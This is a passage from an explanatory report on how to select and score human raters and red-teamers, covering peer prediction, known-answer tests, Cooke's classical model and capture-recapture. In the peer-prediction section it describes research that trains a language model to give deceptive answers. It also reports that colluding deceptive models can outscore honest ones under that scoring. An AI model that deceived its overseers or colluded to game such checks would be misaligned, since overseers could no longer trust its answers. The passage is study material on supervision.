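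That last result is weaker evidence for choosing raters than it seems, because the analysis removed overall differences between people. It shows that a person is more likely to be right on the questions where they predict the group well, not that people who are better at predicting the group are more accurate overall. The paper also reanalyses Wilkening and colleagues' 500 science statements, so the quiz results are not fully independent of each other.

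Two forecasting studies do compare people. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of 1,010 participants' meta-predictions was strongly related to the accuracy of their own forecasts. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made both kinds of prediction, and scores based on the crowd measured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on actual outcomes. Like proxy scores, however, the crowd-based scores would favour people who share the crowd's bias.

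A student thesis, *When are Experts Wiser than the Crowd?* (2017), found a less encouraging result. It repeated a test by Prelec and colleagues in which the people who best predicted others' answers had outperformed the group on state capitals. In the repeat, the best predictors and the group did about equally well, and the group did better on a harder question based on estimating the contents of a jar of beans.

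### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely each answer is. The score of model s is

the sum over the other models t of log P(answer of t, given the answer of s) − log P(answer of t).

If the predictor gives another model's answer a probability of 20% without seeing s's answer and 50% after seeing it, s gains log(2.5) = 0.92. If the probability instead falls to 10%, s loses 0.69. With several predictors, s receives the sum of the scores.

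Qiu and colleagues' first theorem is that if all the models and predictors have a common prior, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. At that equilibrium, the expected score measures how much information a model's answer carries about the others' answers. Changing the answer can't add information, so a model can't raise its expected score by lying.

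The second theorem allows priors to differ, provided that they come from the same population and that the numbers of models and predictors are both at least

16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ).

I limits how strongly answers can be related, L limits how far beliefs can differ, ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, K is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I and L are 1, ε is 0.1, K is 4 and δ is 5%, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of predictors. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

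In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

Peer prediction also became better at detecting deception as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times larger than the predictor. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Qiu and colleagues argue that peer prediction improves because a weaker predictor can't work out the answer itself and relies more on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it much more than a deceptive one.

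Results are mixed for detecting mistakes rather than deception. With a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct. The correlation was −0.04 with 3 billion parameters and −0.16 with 7 billion, which means wrong answers tended to score higher. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across topics within mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

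### What carries over to choosing people

A developer can apply the same basic test to human reviewers by checking whether one reviewer's answers help to predict another's. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models tended to get higher scores than smaller ones from the same family, so the scores can reflect ability as well as honesty. But they used about 37,000 questions, while a specialist may judge only a few dozen pairs of research plans. A human predictor would also probably have abilities similar to the reviewers', and the method was least reliable when there was no large gap in ability.

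The theorems don't solve the selection problem either, because they concern what a rater gains by lying, and a reviewer who sincerely believes that longer plans are better is already honest.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) used simulations and real data from students grading each other's assignments to test whether payments from such schemes reflect the quality of each person's work. The standard schemes mostly measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and the schemes that measured it best were easy to game. Adding a statistical model of how people grade made some schemes both better at measuring quality and harder to game. Payments can reward good work on average and still be too noisy to identify who did it, particularly when each person grades only a few assignments.

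For a developer with a small panel, meta-predictions are therefore more useful for finding items to investigate than for ranking people. Asking for a meta-prediction takes little time once a reviewer has studied the plans. If the minority on an item predicted the vote much better than the majority did, the developer can have somebody examine the minority's reasons. Reviewers whose reasons repeatedly prove good are worth keeping on the panel.

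### Collusion and copied answers

Burrell and Schoenebeck cite experiments in which people paid through peer prediction coordinated on uninformative answers. Language models can similarly score better with deceptive answers when enough of them are deceptive. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests with four participants, the scores favoured honest answers when only one participant was deceptive, but favoured deceptive answers when two or three were. The scoring was less vulnerable to this with a much weaker predictor.

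Raters who copy the same chatbot have the same effect as raters who collude. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch raters who copy. The developer has a chatbot answer the items, then groups the items by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the developer measures how often a rater agrees with a peer on the same item, then subtracts how often the rater's answer on one item matches the peer's answer on a different item.

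Among the pairs of research plans where the chatbot prefers plan A, two careful reviewers might agree on 70%. One reviewer's answer on one pair might match the other's answer on a different pair 55% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.15. A reviewer who copies the chatbot picks A every time, so the two rates are equal and the score is 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on people's preferences between chatbot responses, after replacing some raters with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The method ranked a real rater above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the same method without the chatbot's answers and 68% for the Dawid-Skene algorithm. The method works best when the developer uses the same chatbot as the cheaters, and it may miss raters who form their own opinion and then blend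 it with the chatbot's.

### Knowing the panel without knowing the subject

Someone can predict a community's opinions well without knowing much about its subject. For example, a conference organiser may know which proposals reviewers like but not which ones will work.

The earlier hypothetical panel shows how misleading meta-predictions can be in that case. Six of its ten reviewers always choose the longer plan, which is better in 60% of pairs, and the other four are right 80% of the time. On average, the longer plan gets 92% of the votes when it is better and 68% when it is worse. The table shows how far different people's meta-predictions would be from those figures.

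| Reviewer | Accuracy on the plans | Average error in predicting the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, and knows about the panel's habit | 80% | 7 points |
| Chooses by length and expects 90% to agree | 60% | 10 points |
| Guesses, but always predicts 92% for the longer plan | 50% | 10 points |
| Careful, but expects 80% to agree with their own choice | 80% | 31 points |

The method ranks the careful reviewer who knows about the habit first, but only by a small margin. It ranks an equally accurate reviewer last because they haven't noticed how their colleagues judge. A developer that selected reviewers this way would reject some of its best ones for misunderstanding their colleagues. Hidden repeats and copies with the lengths reversed would better expose the guesser and the reviewers who choose by length.

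The hardest case is when only one rater has the relevant knowledge. Suppose 19 of 20 reviewers approve a plan, and the twentieth rejects it because its main dataset has been withdrawn. "No" gets 5% of the vote. If the others predicted 3%, "no" is surprisingly popular, but one careless click would have had the same effect. If they predicted 10% because someone usually objects, the rule selects "yes". The theory assumes that raters know what evidence others might have, but the 19 have no reason to suspect a problem with the dataset. Asking the twentieth reviewer for a reason would settle the matter, because checking whether a dataset is still available takes only a few minutes.

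## Planting items whose answers are known

A developer could have found that twentieth reviewer beforehand by giving all 20 a plan that relied on a dataset the developer knew was no longer available. Such a plan is a known-answer item, because the developer knows the correct answer and the reviewers don't. Known-answer items measure accuracy directly, so reviewers can't do well on them just by being consistent or by agreeing with their colleagues. However, it is hard to find known-answer items that resemble the work for which correct answers are unavailable.

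### Where the answers can come from

| Source of the answer | Example for reviewers of research plans |
|---|---|
| The developer inserts an error into sound work | A good plan with its control group removed |
| The developer uses an easier version of the task | A small experiment that somebody can run in an afternoon |
| The outcome arrives later | A plan that another team is already carrying out |
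| People with more time or knowledge settle the question | A statistical argument that specialists spent a week checking |

Inserting errors takes little effort, but it tests only for faults that somebody thought of. Later outcomes can reveal other faults, but they take time and depend partly on luck. Specialists' verdicts are available sooner, but they can't show that a candidate judges better than the specialists do.

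Planting easier problems works only if people who judge easy problems well also judge hard ones well. Yin and colleagues mention a similar idea in AI research, where developers train automated evaluators on easier problems and then use them on harder ones. That approach assumes that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose a candidate chooses the better plan in 30 pairs and needs 22 correct answers to pass. If the candidate is right with probability a, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 22 to 30, of

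(number of ways to choose k items from 30) × a^k × (1 − a)^(30 − k).

| True accuracy | Chance of 22 or more right out of 30 | Chance of 43 or more right out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 96% |
| 70% | 43% | 45% |
| 60% | 9% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |

Thirty items separate good judges from poor ones fairly well, but the result also depends on how many of the applicants are good judges. If one applicant in ten is right 80% of the time and the others 60%, about half of those who pass the 30-item test will be from the weaker group. With 60 items, about 28% of those who pass will be from that group.

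The developer can save time by ending the test early for candidates who score poorly. If it drops everyone who gets five or fewer of the first ten items right, it loses only 3% of the candidates who are right 80% of the time, but removes 37% of those who are right 60% of the time and 62% of those who guess.

### Errors that experts have marked

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides ready-made items of this kind, consisting of long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which answers were sound and marked errors in the others. Some of the errors are mistakes that language models made without being asked to. Others are deliberate; either an expert wrote them, or a model inserted them and a person then reviewed the result.

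The researchers score a judge on whether it recognises that an answer is flawed and whether it finds the same error as the expert. The second score matters because a judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. In one set of items, each argument gives the right verdict on a computer program but misidentifies the bug.

Asking candidates to locate the error also makes guessing much harder. If ten flawed proofs have ten steps each, someone who picks a step at random in each proof has about a 1% chance of finding four or more of the errors. Someone who can find 60% of such errors has a 95% chance. The test still needs some sound proofs, because otherwise a candidate who reports an error in every proof will look careful.

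Recchia and colleagues tested language models and not candidate raters, so their results don't show how well these items would identify good human judges.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching tests non-experts on questions that experts can settle. The non-experts work with an AI model whose knowledge falls between theirs and the experts', which gives the method its name. Researchers then check the non-experts' answers against the experts'. Otherwise, the non-experts are in the same position as a reviewer whose work nobody can check.

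Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people consulted a language model while answering questions from two standard test sets. With the model's help, people did better than either they or the model did alone.

That experiment evaluated a way of working, but a developer could use the same set-up to compare people by giving them all the same assistant. The developer would have to choose the questions carefully, because if the assistant is right 80% of the time, a candidate who always copies it will pass the 30-item test 87% of the time. If the developer picks two-option questions so that the assistant is wrong on half of them, a candidate who always copies the assistant, or always contradicts it, will pass less than 1% of the time.

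### When specialists can only rule answers out

Sometimes no specialist can settle the whole question. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, specialists judge only answers in their own field. The researchers pick one of the K possible answers at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the full answer; otherwise, they have only ruled out one option.

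Yin and colleagues use these responses to estimate an AI system's accuracy, but the same calculation would work for a person who chooses among the K answers. Ruled-out options carry less information than full answers. To estimate an accuracy of A equally precisely, the developer needs

1 + (K − 2)/A

times as many of them. With four options and a candidate who is right 80% of the time, that is 3.5 times as many. Of 65 questions, about 16 would get a full answer and 49 a ruled-out option, and together they would be roughly as informative as 30 full answers. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it can't score a written review of a research plan.

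### Waiting for results

TasteVal, which scores research judgment by the results of experiments, shows how much time and computing it can take to test people this way. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, at least two for each of eight problems. The researchers spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then proposed experiments for a coding agent to run, using up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. They could follow their progress on one set of data, but their final score came from another set that they never saw.

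An attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages. Results varied widely between researchers, but each made only one attempt, so a good result may reflect talent, luck or a problem that suited them.

The completed experiments would be more practical for testing reviewers. Jaffe and Sherburn asked language models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. A developer could ask human candidates the same questions, which would take far less time than a full attempt.

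Even these answers depend partly on luck. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied. A perfect predictor would still have at least a third as much error as someone who repeated the previous experiment's score. Pairs of experiments with close scores therefore make poor test items, because the better design may score lower by chance.

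Forecasting has the same problem. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. The Forecasting Proficiency Test, the one-hour test described earlier, lowers that number by combining real forecasting questions with short reasoning tasks. One task checks whether people mistakenly treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10, and another checks whether they revise a probability correctly after seeing new evidence.

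In an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy, and the full test explained more than 60%. The forecasting questions took a month or more to resolve, but they apparently measured something the quicker tasks did not. A developer testing reviewers should likewise include samples of real reviewing.

The test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. The latest abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that two-thirds of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored above the 75th percentile. A developer that accepted only the top quarter of scorers would reject about a third of the superforecasters.

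### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is the most developed system for scoring experts on known answers. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the formulas and applies them to 11 experts who estimated quantities such as the amount of walleye in Lake Erie.

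For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges, with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. After N seed questions, the analyst finds the share s of true values that fell in each range and calculates

2N × (sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p)).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

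Suppose two reviewers estimate the benchmark scores that 20 completed projects reached. Reviewer A's four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, exactly as expected, so A's calibration score is 1. Reviewer B's ranges contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the formula gives 12.4 and B's calibration score is 0.006. B was too confident, because B's outer values should have enclosed 90% of the results but enclosed only 60%.

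With ten projects and the same proportions, B's score would be 0.10, which is much weaker evidence of overconfidence. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculates that after ten questions, someone as overconfident as B has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert. He suggests about 20 questions to detect overconfidence this severe. Even 50 aren't enough to identify experts whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

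The information score measures how precise the estimates are. For each question, the analyst takes the interval that covers every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. In the simplest version, r is the share of this interval that each of the expert's four ranges takes up, and the score is

sum over the four ranges of p × ln(p / r),

averaged over the questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 gets 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.15. The true answer has almost no effect on this score, so an expert can raise it just by sounding more certain.

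An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best score for the experts' combined estimates. These are some of the results from the fish study:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.651 |
| 8 | 0.615 | 1.086 | 0.668 |
| 9 | 0.528 | 1.288 | 0.680 |
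| 3 | 0.006 | 1.470 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.000002 | 1.381 | 0.000003 |
| All 11, weighted equally | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.092 |

Of the 11 experts, experts 3 and 6 gave the most precise estimates and were the worst calibrated. Expert 9 had the highest product, but the best cut-off excluded everyone except expert 4, who got all the weight. The model is meant to produce good combined estimates, so a weight of zero doesn't show that an expert is incompetent.

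Raters who only choose between two plans don't give ranges, so a developer could use the Brier score for them. Cooke objects to adding up such scores and gives the example of two people who forecast the chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is badly calibrated but gets the better score, because it rains on every day they rate above 50% and on no other day. The objection is fair if the developer needs accurate probabilities, but a developer that only needs to know which plan is better should prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%.

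### The dispute over new questions

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on other questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether they do. He removed one seed question at a time, calculated weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted estimates beat equally weighted ones in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

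Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of these results and found them correct, but argued that the method was biased against weighting because removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly. His later paper illustrates this with two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's weight four times the second's, which raises the forecast of heads to 68%. That forecast is then tested on the removed tail.

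Cooke instead split the seed questions in half in 13 studies and used each half to predict the other. The weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Other researchers later repeated the analysis with many different splits, and the weights did better in 45 of 62 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weights did better in 42 of 49 newer studies.

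Much of this evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, but they have published the data, and the results are hard to attribute to luck. On questions outside the training set, the weighted estimates had a lower average calibration score than estimates with equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but their narrower ranges gave them the advantage.

Weighting the experts can't make up for a poor panel either. In a study of fistula, all eight experts scored badly, and weights based on one or two seed questions did better than equal weights in only 21 of 55 trials.

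Whether the differences between experts are real is more relevant to choosing individuals. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly exchanging answers among the members of each panel. If some experts are consistently better than others, this should mix their good answers with others' bad ones and change the panel's scores. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies.

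So some experts really were better than others, but it was harder to tell which. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers tried every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions were included. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method but not any particular set of weights. A developer should be cautious about hiring whoever comes first on a short test.

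### Recognisable plants, leaked answers and wrong keys

A candidate may recognise an inserted error without understanding it. If a model removes a control group from a plan, a later paragraph may still mention the group, or the new sentence may have a different style. The developer can make harmless edits to the sound plans as well, so that signs of editing don't reveal which plans contain errors. The developer can also give the test to people who don't know the subject. If they find the errors more often than chance, some of the errors can be found without expertise.

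Answers can also leak, because a candidate may have read about a completed project or may use a chatbot trained on text about it. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the TasteVal problems private for this reason, and barred the human researchers from using AI to design or interpret experiments.

Answers to questions about the future can't leak because nobody has them yet, as Epoch AI points out about ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters. But candidates can still copy other people's forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current prediction market price, which is itself a forecast. According to the forum post *The copier line*, none of 527 tests showed a forecaster reliably beating the price it had received. A good score on such questions may therefore show only that the forecaster copied a good source. The developer should compare candidates' forecasts with the best forecast they could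 have copied.

Wrong answer keys are harder to notice. In FindTheFlaws, experts marked all 190 mathematics items as reliable but only 222 of the 319 medical ones. Some of the other 97 may have been ambiguous rather than wrong, but a developer that used all 319 could still penalise good doctors.

If a share e of the keys to two-option questions is wrong at random, a candidate with accuracy a appears to be right with probability

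a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, someone who is right 80% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time, and their chance of passing the 30-item test falls from 87% to 63%. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the chance of passing falls only from 9% to 6%. The damage is worse if the wrong keys reflect a popular mistake, because people who make that mistake get credit for it. When several of the best candidates give the same answer and it is marked wrong, somebody should recheck the item.

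### Whether the skill carries over

Even a perfect set of known-answer items measures skill only on the kinds of items whose answers can be known. For example, a reviewer who notices missing control groups may be bad at judging whether an original idea will work.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between the two skills. Suppose candidates' accuracy on checkable items averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Scores on a 30-item test would then correlate about 0.77 with skill on such items. If the real work required only that skill, the higher scorer of two candidates would be the better reviewer about 78% of the time, by the bell-curve approximation used earlier. If the two skills correlate at only 0.5, the figure falls to 63%. A test four times as long would raise it only to 65%, so the developer would do better to spend the money on making the items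 more realistic.

There is little direct evidence about how large this correlation is. All the items in *FindTheFlaws* and TasteVal have answers, and studies of Cooke's model mostly use some seed questions to predict others. Colson and Cooke (2017) acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers can rarely test the weights on questions outside the seed set. Cooke and colleagues add that if experts differed because of something specific to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the questions of interest.

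The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* comes closer to a test. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made both short-term forecasts and estimates of long-term threats to humanity. Outcomes are now available for 38 of the short-term questions. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the long-term risks, so it gave little help in deciding whose estimates to believe. Short-term skill may still matter for the long-term questions, since nobody knows the right answers to those yet. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

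The short-term results show that a good record can mislead when the subject changes. Superforecasters had earned their reputation on other questions, and across all 38 questions they were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But on four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from subject experts. A developer that wanted forecasts about AI would have done better to choose the subject experts.

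TasteVal provides some evidence from models. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to work out whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The better model stayed well ahead, which suggests that a large difference in skill can persist without clear feedback, though the ranking of two reviewers with similar scores might easily reverse.

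A developer can partly test for this by using known-answer items that resemble the real work to different degrees. For research plans, it could ask candidates to find inserted statistical errors, then to predict the results of small completed experiments, and finally to predict the results of a few larger projects whose results have just come in. If the candidates who find the statistical errors don't predict the larger projects' results well, their scores on the error test give little reason to trust them with plans that nobody will carry out.

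## Judging red-teamers by what they find and miss

A rater who compares research plans gives an answer for every pair, so somebody could later check each answer. Red-teamers choose where to look and report only the faults they find. Those faults are often easy to confirm. If a red-teamer reports that a model invents citations, a colleague can repeat the request and look up the citations. But there is no record of the faults the red-teamer missed, so a report of no problems may mean either that the model is safe or that the search was weak.

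A good red-teamer finds faults, covers different kinds of fault, and judges how serious each one is. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. Someone might report fifty invented citations without noticing that the model's output also includes false claims to have run tests. Someone else might find both faults but rate the less harmful one as more serious.

### Estimating what two testers missed

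When two red-teamers search the same model independently, a developer can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws they both missed. Biologists use it when they can't count every animal in a forest. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults inspectors have missed.

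Suppose the first tester finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first tester found 10 of the second's 15 faults, which suggests a detection rate of 67%. The second found 10 of the first's 20, or 50%. If 20 faults are 67% of the total, the total is 30. In general,

estimated total = (first tester's faults × second tester's faults) / faults in common.

| | Second tester found it | Second tester missed it |
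|---|---|---|
| First tester found it | 10 | 10 |
| First tester missed it | 5 | 5 (estimated) |

The formula can be biased when there are few faults. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated two-person code inspections and recommended Chapman's correction, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here the corrected estimate is 29.5 faults, though chance would still typically shift it by three or four.

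Capture-recapture is useful for judging whether even the better tester is good enough, but the overlap doesn't show which tester is better. Both detection rates use the same estimated total, so their ratio is always 20 to 15, and a simple count would rank the testers the same way.

### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose the model has 60 faults, but 30 of them appear only in long projects that neither tester tried. The testers get the same counts as before from the other 30, so the estimate is still 30. Their true detection rates are 33% and 25%, half the rates calculated from the formula.

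Shared methods have a similar effect. If there are 30 faults but both testers work from the same checklist, they might both find 13 of the same faults instead of 10. The estimated total falls to 23 and the estimated detection rates rise to 87% and 65%, although neither tester has found more faults.

Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one tester concentrates on statistics and the other on laboratory safety, they might find only two of the same faults. The formula would then give an estimate of 150 faults and detection rates of 13% and 10%, making two good specialists look incompetent. A developer should therefore apply the formula only to kinds of fault that both testers looked for. The developer also has to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same fault. Failing to match two of the ten faults that both testers found would raise the estimate from 30 to about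 38.

In practice the estimates are usually too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections of requirements documents by NASA software professionals. Each document had 15 to 29 defects that were already known. Six to eight people had read each document, working alone, and the researchers combined their results into imaginary teams of two to six.

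The researchers wanted a typical error within 20% and no extreme errors. No method met this standard with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the jackknife, one of the steadier methods, typically gave totals 27% too low, and another method once gave a total 15 times too high.

Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for larger teams because it allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for k testers,

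estimated total = distinct faults found + (faults found by only one tester) × (k − 1)/k.

If four testers find 40 distinct faults, and 20 of those faults are each found by only one tester, the estimated total is 40 + 20 × 3/4 = 55. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reviewed a decade of work and found that most evaluations favoured this method, but that more experience of using it in real projects was needed.

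### How much professionals differ

Usability specialists look for features of software that confuse its users. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, asked four evaluators to analyse recordings of the same four test sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Of these, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), by the same researchers, reports that the evaluators overlapped more on severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by only one.

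Researchers call this the evaluator effect and usually measure it by any-two agreement, the number of problems that two people both found divided by the number that either found. For the two red-teamers in the example, it is 10/25, or 40%. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found average agreement between 5% and 65%. The effect appeared among both beginners and experienced evaluators.

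Evaluators disagree partly because they look at different things. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports a median agreement of 27% across 33 results, but a median of 59% when evaluators watched the same test sessions. If two evaluators are equally good, work independently and face equally findable problems, 27% agreement means each finds about 43% of the problems, and 59% means each finds about 74%.

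So two competent testers can easily produce very different lists of faults. Frequent disagreement with the panel is a warning sign in raters on a task that most people do well, but it may be a strength in red-teamers, because the person who finds confirmed faults that nobody else found adds the most.

The share of the group's faults that each person found is also a misleading measure. Sauro points out that someone who tests alone always gets 100%. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen asked nine experienced professionals to analyse the same recordings, and each reported 33% of the group's problems on average. If no two of them had reported the same problem, the average would still have been 11%. The measure also excludes any problems that all nine missed.

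### Ten security testers on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recruited ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. Together, the testers found 49 distinct valid weaknesses, with individual totals from 3 to 13. Two of the weaknesses were each found by most testers, but the others were usually found by only one or two people. The average tester found about 14% of the group's total.

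Time spent actively working didn't predict success, partly because some testers started automated scans and came back later for the results. The top scorer had also studied the network before the test began. A developer that compares testers by faults found per hour should therefore give everyone the same total time, including preparation.

The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. Lin and colleagues gave points for how serious each weakness was and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

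| Tester | Findings submitted | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| P4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |

P4 ranks first on severity but third overall because the overall score includes points for difficulty. If the developer wants to fix the most dangerous faults, P4 was the best tester. Points for difficulty make more sense for identifying someone who might later find faults that others can't.

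Lin and colleagues also tested two versions of an AI agent built on 2025 models. Each version submitted 11 findings, but 82% were valid for one and only 55% for the other. The developer should count only confirmed faults, because checking a false report takes someone else's time.

These results come from a single network, and a tester's success may not carry over to another system. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* likewise notes that usability specialists may find many problems in one interface and few in the next. The developer should therefore have each candidate search several models before ranking the candidates.

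### Judging how serious a fault is

Professionals disagree about severity even when they find the same problem. In the study by Hertzum and colleagues, 24% to 30% of the problems that several people reported were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

Security specialists also disagree with their own earlier severity ratings. They often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to eight questions into a severity score from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users rate common vulnerabilities. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of those 59 gave a different severity rating.

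That figure counts everyone who changed at least one rating, and the researchers planned for each person to rate four vulnerabilities. If every rating had a 25% chance of changing, 68% of people would change at least one of their four. So the typical rating was probably more stable than the figure suggests.

Wunder and colleagues found that problems with the scale affected rating accuracy more than the raters' experience did. If most red-teamers change their answers to the same question, the developer should rewrite the question before blaming them. The problem is more likely to be an individual red-teamer if that person changes answers far more often than the rest. The CWS index also works for repeated severity ratings.

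### What counts as a fault in an AI model

A security tester can often demonstrate a weakness by exploiting it, but whether a model's output is harmful may be a matter of opinion. In an early large red-teaming exercise, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attempts by crowd workers to get harmful output from models. They found that reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022).

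Practitioners still report the same difficulty. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes interviews with 22 red-teamers, who said that harmfulness depends on law, language and culture. In some legal cases, they could not tell whether an output counted as a success.

According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the number of harmful outputs found depends on the search procedure and the scoring rule as well as the model. A tester whose reports go to a strict reviewer may therefore seem less skilled than one with a lenient reviewer. Kaur also cites *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which concludes that the conditions for comparing success rates across AI systems are rarely met.

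The developer can reduce the problem by writing down what counts as a fault before testing starts and having two people judge each report without knowing who sent it. It should separately count the reports on which they disagree. Otherwise a tester who submits many borderline cases could rise or fall in the rankings depending on who reviews them.

Models also respond differently to the same request. Kaur describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which one prompt disrupted the model in only about half of its sampled responses. A reviewer who tried such a prompt once would have about a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting the report. With five tries, the chance would be about 3%.

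### Experts and lay testers

Deciding whether an output is harmful can require knowledge that most red-teamers don't have. In Anthropic's crop disease exercise, for example, a tester without specialist training might have missed the tradeoff between resistance genes.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that instructions for human red-teamers tend to be long and specific to a field, and often specify the expertise needed. Instructions for AI agents more often ask for harm in general. Some tell the agent to act as an expert but give little detail about what that means.

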